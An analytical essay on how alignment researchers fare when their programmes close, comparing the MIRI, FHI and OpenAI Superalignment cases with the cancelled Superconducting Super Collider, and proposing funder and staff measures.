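Researchers who train and test models have skills that many other employers can use. The team at Google DeepMind prepared data, trained networks and checked whether a result held up on unfamiliar examples. Companies that develop AI need people to do this work, whether or not they are interested in sparse autoencoders. These researchers resemble the particle physicists who could show a software company working code.

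A theorist's knowledge is more specific. Demski mainly studies when an AI system that can modify itself would preserve the properties that make it safe. His mathematical ability would be useful elsewhere, but few employers need someone who has thought about that question for years. In 2020 MIRI explained that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from research they were "particularly suited for". Several people advised Demski to continue roughly what he had been doing. Given the pivot penalty, that was reasonable advice about his research, but he still needed someone to fund it.

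The Berkeley detector group was able to join ATLAS because the LHC needed its experience, but MIRI's theorists had no equivalent project to join. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) described trying to set up a shared home for them, a new organisation called AFFINE. It applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and it looked as though they would have to apply separately. The commenter also said the team hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter thought individuals should follow their own ideas at first, so the lack of a common plan may not have been a failure.

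FHI's AI governance group did move as a team. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the group, which became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The group studies policy rather than technical alignment, but its case suggests that a group with a leader and a clear subject can survive the loss of its institution. It also moved almost three years before FHI closed, while its members still had jobs. The people who stayed at FHI until 2024 had to plan their next steps after the faculty had announced that their contracts would end.

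### The job market and the terms of leaving

The physicists of 1994 entered a market with too few research jobs. Alignment researchers face at least two markets. Someone who can train and test large models can apply to AI companies, while a theorist may depend on a few foundations and donors. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million, or about 69%, of the support MIRI listed for 2020, and was FHI's most important funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI in 2020 and later received AFFINE's application. When so few organisations fund a subject, a researcher who loses the confidence of one can have hardly anywhere else to apply. Particle physicists depended on the Department of Energy in much the same way.

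Small donations are unlikely to fill the gap. Demski invited readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular payments, where the highest level was initially $50 a month. He would have needed 100 supporters at that level to receive $60,000 a year before fees. Readers urged him to add higher levels, and someone soon signed up for $500 a month, but he didn't expect donations to become his main income.

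The SSC's staff had 60 to 90 days' pay after their notices. FHI's remaining staff had at most about half a year from the faculty's announcement to the closure, although the hiring freeze had been a warning for much longer. MIRI's theorists also had some warning, but Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and then on applications. Those months of uncertainty gave him less time to finish his work than the same period of guaranteed pay would have.

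Staff at AI companies may have more to lose from the terms of their departure than the physicists did. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to MIRI's newsletter, which summarised her report, executives had since told former employees they wouldn't enforce the agreements. A researcher bound by such a promise might struggle to explain to a new employer why a programme had ended. Jim Dunlea of GEM had trouble explaining his work to employers even though he was free to talk about it.

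Some departures are also hostile. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust". The three had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. These were individual dismissals, not the end of a programme, but people who leave in a dispute are unlikely to get their employer's help in moving their work elsewhere.

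### Jobs that speed up AI

For many alignment researchers, the best-paid outside option is probably a job making AI systems more capable. Taking that job may leave everyone else less time to make those systems safe, whereas physicists who left for banks after the SSC was cancelled didn't make physics harder for those who stayed.

MIRI's leaders would consider such a move harmful. In 2020, Soares described alignment as a field working under a deadline, and by 2024 MIRI was calling for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. On this view, it would be better if a displaced researcher went into finance.

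Other researchers think these jobs can help with safety. People who work on the strongest models can see those models' failures early and may be able to influence how a company trains and releases them. Some research can also make models both safer and more useful, for example by getting them to follow instructions more reliably. Demski, who thinks researchers should keep dangerous capabilities work secret, still calls the distinction between capabilities and safety "somewhat fraught".

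The argument about influence looks weaker after what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, yet they couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. A newly hired engineer would presumably have much less influence than he did.

A commenter on MIRI's newsletter proposed a useful measure for the trade-off, which is the time left multiplied by the rate at which researchers learn about alignment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 people work on alignment and have 1,000 days before someone builds a dangerous system. If one of them leaves for a bank, the field loses 1,000 days of one person's work, or two days' work by all 500. If that person instead joins an AI company and brings the dangerous system forward by a day, the field loses about three days' work by all 500.

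In this example, most of the damage comes from losing the researcher, and only a third from speeding up AI. The researcher could make up for this by helping the remaining 499 people work 0.3% faster, for instance by sharing what they learned about the strongest models. But if someone talented enough to make the system arrive ten days earlier left, the field would lose about 12 days' work, which would be much harder for them to make up. The effect would be smaller if the company could have hired someone almost as good, as banks probably could in 1994.

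The disagreement therefore depends partly on the person. It seems a mistake to treat every capabilities job as equally harmful, or for a funder to assume that a researcher's departure causes no problem because the new job pays well. If speeding up AI is harmful at all, paying a very able researcher to stay in alignment is worth more than paying an equally able physicist to stay in physics.

### AI systems as competitors

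Physicists who left research in 1994 were lucky that companies soon wanted many more programmers. Alignment researchers can't count on a similar rise in demand, because AI systems now do part of the programming and research work that these researchers would be looking for.

The effect on pay depends on which skills the AI systems replace. Suppose the invented worker, whose general skills earn $40,000, earns half of that for writing routine code and half for choosing what to study and judging the results. If AI systems halve what employers will pay for routine code, the same skills earn only $30,000. Employers would have to pay 50% more for the worker's judgement to make up the difference.

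If AI systems make experiments cheaper, researchers will have many more results to check, and some will be misleading. Researchers who tested sparse autoencoders were repeatedly fooled by results that looked good until they tried a better comparison. An employer who runs ten times as many experiments has a greater need for people who can spot such errors. But AI systems may also get better at checking results, and a company that used to employ several experienced researchers might then need only one.

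Junior staff are more exposed in either case, because they are more likely to be doing the routine work and usually learn judgement by doing it. At the SSC, younger people also tended to lack a permanent post elsewhere. Junior staff on a closed alignment programme could therefore lose the work they learn from and have no post to return to.

Theorists might benefit if they can wait. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter arguing that theoretical research could be critical if AI systems become able to help with it, because people would need to have it ready. Demski also wanted to work on using modern AI to speed up safety research. If they are right, knowledge that few employers will pay for today could become valuable within a few years. Somebody would have to support the theorists until then, and the small amount AFFINE received suggests funders weren't convinced.

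All this makes it riskier for alignment researchers to take a temporary job and hope for a recovery. A physicist who became a programmer in 1994 gained experience just before it became scarce, whereas a researcher who retrains as an ordinary programmer now may be moving into work that AI systems will take over.

### Some predictions

The SSC and the alignment closures suggest what might happen when a technical programme with 20 or more staff closes. The predictions below are for two years after the closure, and their thresholds are rough judgements.

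| If the programme closes and... | Then probably... | This would be wrong if... |
|---|---|---|
| most staff train and test models | at least three-quarters still work in AI, but fewer than half on the same agenda | more than a quarter have left AI, or most are still on the same agenda |
| most staff do theory, and no other organisation wants to fund it | fewer than a third work together at a new organisation | half or more do |
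| another organisation needs the method and offers jobs within three months | at least one group of five or more moves together | the staff scatter despite the offers |
| senior staff have permanent jobs or savings and junior staff don't | junior staff leave alignment at a higher rate | senior staff leave at the same rate or higher |

The prediction about theorists comes largely from what happened to MIRI's team, so only another closure can test it properly. The prediction about teams moving together relies on the Berkeley group, which had an employer willing to pay its members for more than a year. If staff have to wait for salaries, even a good match may not be enough to keep a team together.

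Seniority could also have a different effect in AI. At the SSC, people with secure jobs could wait and stay in physics, but Superalignment's leaders resigned. Well-known AI researchers may be the first to leave an employer because they can easily find another job. The prediction is about leaving alignment altogether, so somebody who resigns to do similar work at another company wouldn't count.

Researchers could begin testing these ideas with Superalignment's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They could trace its 12 authors' later jobs from public pages. With so few people, one person's decision would change the result by more than eight percentage points. People who wrote a prominent paper also probably had better opportunities than colleagues whose work was less visible. A count of all the staff, including those who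 never published, would be much more useful.

### What funders and staff could do

A funder could pay a few people to stay and hand over the work, as the National Research Council proposed for the SSC. In a programme with 25 staff, keeping five people for six months would cost 10% of a normal year's spending on staff. Those five could label the data, write down which experiments had failed and answer questions from other groups.

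The original staff should do this, because the SSC's auditors doubted the accuracy of an index made by people who hadn't written the documents. A funder should also set the money aside before announcing the closure, because DOE learned too late that it could have afforded to keep people on. Nobody tried the council's proposal, so there is no evidence that it would have worked. An alignment programme may need a smaller group, since other researchers can copy its software, unlike the SSC's magnets.

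Paying to move a whole team is worthwhile only when another organisation needs that team. The Berkeley group and FHI's governance team both had useful work to go to. A large joint grant could have kept MIRI's theorists together, but it might also have prolonged work on an approach that had little chance of succeeding. A funder could, for example, offer a year's salary for any group that another laboratory agrees to take. Where an employer has other research, moving people internally is probably cheaper. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped improving autoencoders, it kept its colleagues and much of its equipment, and had new questions to study straight away.

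Long notice would help staff who can't find a job in 60 or 90 days, but good people may leave during a slow closure. FHI's decline lasted about four years, and many of its best people left during the hiring freeze. Most of the damage from interrupted NIH grants also came early. This suggests that funders should guarantee pay from the day they announce a closure and keep the closure short. Staff who find work quickly should be able to keep the rest of the money, so that they have no reason to delay leaving. Funders could pay a bonus to the few people needed for the handover if they stay to the end.

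Publishing code and data is probably the easiest step, and it helps even if everyone leaves. Google DeepMind had already released a set of autoencoders called Gemma Scope, so other researchers could continue the work without hiring anyone from the team. Published work also helps staff show a new employer what they can do. MIRI kept most of the research in its 2017 programme private by default, which must have made this harder for the people who left. Demski thought secrecy had slowed research by depriving it of outside feedback, and planned to work more openly.

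Some results may be too dangerous to publish, particularly if they would help someone build more capable AI. Those could go to a trusted laboratory instead. Funders should agree on the rules when a programme starts, because people who are angry about a closure or afraid of losing shares would find it hard to negotiate them later.

Staff can protect themselves too. Barry Barish and Gary Sanders could wait for LIGO partly because both had kept their old jobs while working on the SSC. Most alignment researchers can't arrange that, but they can publish regularly, learn methods that other groups use and stay in touch with people outside their agenda. Even a small joint project with experimentalists might make it easier for a theorist to move to other work.

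### Would easier exits weaken commitment?

A serious objection to making closures less painful is that researchers may give up on a difficult problem too soon if they know they will have six months' pay and help finding a job. Funders may also find it easier to stop a promising agenda if nobody suffers much. LIGO took decades to detect gravitational waves and nearly failed along the way, and the newer results on sparse autoencoders suggest that early judgments can be too harsh.

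FHI's experience offers some support for this view. It gave people contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg writes that this selected for people who loved the work over those mainly interested in a career. If he is right, some insecurity can help an organisation find committed researchers. But it may also drive away equally committed people who have children or no savings. Sandberg had little way of knowing how well people who never applied would have done.

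Other cases suggest that people with somewhere else to go can still be committed to a project. Sanders had a job at Los Alamos to return to, yet he helped build GEM from several rejected proposals.

Security also makes it easier to admit that something isn't working. When every salary depends on one method, the people best able to judge it have a strong reason to defend it. Smith and colleagues had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders but could publish negative results about them, probably in part because their team had plenty of other work. MIRI's leaders stopped their 2017 project although they had enough money to continue. Sandberg himself warns that organisations can lose their purpose and keep using resources that others need.

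Making it easier to leave a programme may cost little compared with continuing it. Offering six months' pay to all 25 people in a programme would cost 12.5 person-years of salary. If the offer leads a failing programme to close more than six months earlier than it otherwise would, it saves more than it costs. The offer is much less worthwhile if it also causes people to abandon good programmes.

A funder could reduce that risk by paying only when it closes a programme, not when individuals resign from one that is still running. Staff would then have little reason to leave early, but could report bad results without risking their next rent payment. The funder could still lose patience too soon, so it should ask outside reviewers to assess the work before closing a programme.
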